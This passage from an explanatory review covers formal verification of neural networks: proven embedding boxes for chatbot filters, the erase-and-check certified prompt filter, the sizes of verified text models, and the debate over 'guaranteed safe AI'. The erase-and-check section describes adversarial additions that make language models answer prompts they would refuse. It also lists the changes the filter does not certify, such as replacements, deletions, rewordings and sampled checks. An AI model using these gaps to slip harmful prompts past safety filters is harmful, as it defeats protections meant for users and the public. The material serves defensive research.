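The smallest boxes are easy to verify but almost useless. For the medical questions, they contain only 10 of 11,209 new variants. Making ε ten times larger multiplies the volume of a 30-dimensional box by 10³⁰, and most proofs then fail.

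Boxes around variants are proven more often, especially after adversarial training on those boxes. With this training, Marabou proved 45.12% of the boxes for robot questions and 82.24% for medical ones. α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the medical boxes, although the paper claims elsewhere that Marabou's approach verifies more.

The shares of new variants inside boxes overstate how many the proofs cover, because they include boxes for which no proof exists. If proven boxes contained as many new variants as the others, proofs would cover only about a fifth of the new robot questions and a quarter of the medical ones. The same kinds of program produced both the boxes and the test sentences, so people's own paraphrases may fall outside the boxes more often. The advantage of using variants is also uneven. For medical questions, their boxes contained only 28 more test sentences than the ε = 0.05 boxes,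 despite having about 200 times the average volume.

The third problem is that a box can contain a sentence that should have a different label. When Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If its vector lies in a proven box, the proof guarantees that the network mislabels it. Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the share of boxes that contain at least one such sentence, and recommend reporting it alongside the share of proven boxes.

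Two people also judged 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions, one judge confirmed the original label in 78% of cases and the other in 70%. Their agreement on individual labels was poor (a coefficient of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement), even on a question as narrow as whether someone is asking if the listener is a robot.

Adversarial training on the boxes had a practical benefit that doesn't depend on the proofs. On altered test sentences, the robot filter with the smallest encoder recognised 94.66% of the relevant questions after this training, up from 71.86%. The share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 94.77% to 81.25%, but a chatbot that must always disclose what it is can tolerate some unnecessary disclosures.

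The embedding gap is not peculiar to text. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a complete system as

u(f(e(p)))

where e turns a real problem p into numbers, f is the network, and u turns the network's output into an answer or action. Verifiers usually prove properties of f. In ACAS Xu, e only rescales distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can translate a requirement exactly. For the text filters, e is itself a trained network. The smallest encoder that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the classifier, and no proof covers it.

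### Filtering prompts with a guarantee

Adding text to a request can make a language model answer something it would normally refuse, and new attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that were tested but not proven to work. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter, erase-and-check, with a guarantee against such additions. The filter works directly on tokens, so it avoids the problem of boxes in embedding space that contain no sentences.

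Erase-and-check runs an ordinary safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe, on a prompt and on shortened versions of it. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them as harmful. Suppose the filter labels the prompt A B C as harmful, and an attacker appends X Y. If the procedure erases up to two tokens from the end, it checks A B C X Y, A B C X and A B C. It rejects the altered prompt because the filter labels A B C as harmful.

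The argument works for any added tokens, as long as there are at most d of them, where d is the largest number that the procedure erases. It needs no bounds on hidden units and no assumption about how the attacker chose the tokens. But the cost depends heavily on where the attacker may put them. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long after the attack, the procedure has to check this many shortened versions:

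| Permitted additions | Number of versions if d = 20 |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| One block anywhere | 1,810 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | More than 5 · 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters, Llama 2, a general language model that they asked to judge each prompt, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for separate tokens took an average of 0.32 seconds with d = 2, 4.59 seconds with d = 4 and 28.11 seconds with d = 6.

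The certified detection rate is the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter detects, so measuring it requires no attack. It was 92% for Llama 2 on 520 prompts and 100% for DistilBERT on 120. By the 3/n rule, detecting all 120 prompts shows with 95% confidence that the DistilBERT filter misses fewer than 2.5% of similar prompts. Prompts from another source could be harder to detect.

A filter that rejects everything would also have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the results on safe prompts matter just as much. Each additional version the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly rejected 1% of safe texts and its errors were independent, it would reject 19% of safe prompts when checking 21 versions of each. In practice, the errors are far from independent, and Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. When the procedure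 erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

Faster versions of the procedure lack the guarantee. One checks only a random selection of the shortened prompts. In a test, it detected more than 90% of the altered harmful prompts when it checked 30% of the shortened ones. An attacker's prompt can still get through if the selection doesn't include the original harmful prompt.

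Even the full procedure covers only additions. If the attacker replaces, deletes or rewords part of the original request, none of the shortened versions is guaranteed to match it. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. They also don't certify that safe prompts are still classified as safe after an alteration, because they see little reason to make a harmless request look harmful.

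The paper's title suggests a broader guarantee than the theorem provides. The guarantee covers only the filter's verdict on a prompt, and the proof does not involve the language model behind the filter. If the filter fails to recognise a harmful request in its original form, the procedure guarantees nothing about altered versions. The model could also give a harmful answer to a prompt that the filter correctly labels safe.

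### The size of verified language models

Casadio and colleagues compare 16 earlier methods for verifying networks that process text, published between 2019 and 2023. The largest networks in each group had roughly these sizes:

| Method | Changes covered | Parameters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Changes to words or characters | 100,000 | Certain |
| Linear bounds and zonotopes | ε-regions around word vectors | 1 million | Certain |
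| Randomised smoothing and related methods | Changes to words or characters | 1 billion | Probabilistic |

The certain guarantees assume exact arithmetic. For the billion-parameter network, the method allowed a 5% chance of error and used 5,000 samples.

The tasks were much simpler than writing an answer. For nearly all the datasets, a network only has to choose one of a few classes, for instance whether a film review is positive or negative. Only one of the datasets that the earlier methods used, a collection of toxic comments, was obviously related to safety.

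Welbl and colleagues (2020) proposed the requirement that a network never become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. This is sensible for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, because removing evidence shouldn't strengthen a conclusion. The requirement can be written as an exact formula because the set of possible deletions is finite.

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition share the basic architecture of current language models but are still far smaller, with at most 76,000 parameters. The smallest version of Llama 2 has 7 billion, about 90,000 times as many. A verifier that could handle a model of that size would still need a formula that defines an acceptable answer.

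### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose using proofs to establish the safety of AI systems in general. Their framework requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

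For an insulin pump, for example, the world model could be a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin. The specification could require blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level, and the verifier would have to prove that the pump's controller never gives a dose that, according to the equations, would lower blood sugar to that level. If an illness changes the patient's response, the proof still holds for the equations but no longer guarantees that the patient's blood sugar will stay above the dangerous level.

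Biology and most of the physical world have no complete set of rules from which to build such a model. Even with better rules, a prediction would need accurate measurements of starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. Engineers have long faced these limits when applying formal methods to ordinary systems. Chip makers, for example, prove that individual arithmetic circuits are correct but rely on simulation for much of the complete processor.

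Requirements about people are at least as hard to specify. "Do not deceive the user" depends on what the user believes, and "do not cause harm" depends on which risks the people affected would accept. The two judges in the robot experiment disagreed about a far simpler concept than deception or harm.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that specifying biological harm is "wildly past the state of the art". A proof that a molecule or DNA sequence is harmless would require knowing what it does in the human body, and he points out that biologists don't know the function of much human RNA.

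Some supporters of guaranteed safety accept many of these objections and still want to pursue the programme. They expect that over the next decade attackers will become much stronger, so tests will give less assurance against them, and AI systems will become much better at mathematics. A world model can also include uncertainty instead of predicting everything exactly. In the insulin example, the equations could allow for a range of patient responses, and a cautious controller might satisfy the specification for all of them. A wider range protects more patients, but the verifier can approve fewer doses.

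The success of vibecheck, the verifier built with an AI coding tool, supports part of this reply by suggesting that AI can make verification software cheaper. But the main objection is about the world model and the specification, which cheaper software doesn't address. For example, a faster verifier would not have settled which rephrasings still count as questions about a robot.

The case for proofs is strongest where the requirement concerns software. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write formally verified programs, but argues that it does not replace work on AI safety. He thinks anyone who offered only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. That objection is weaker if developers use verified software to restrict a capable system.

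Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can operate other programs, is allowed to send email only to addresses on a fixed list. A small conventional program can check every message before it is sent, and engineers can prove that this program never lets through a message to an address that isn't on the list. The proof holds regardless of the language model's size or prompt, as long as the agent has no other way to send email. The proof doesn't cover what the agent writes to the people on the list.
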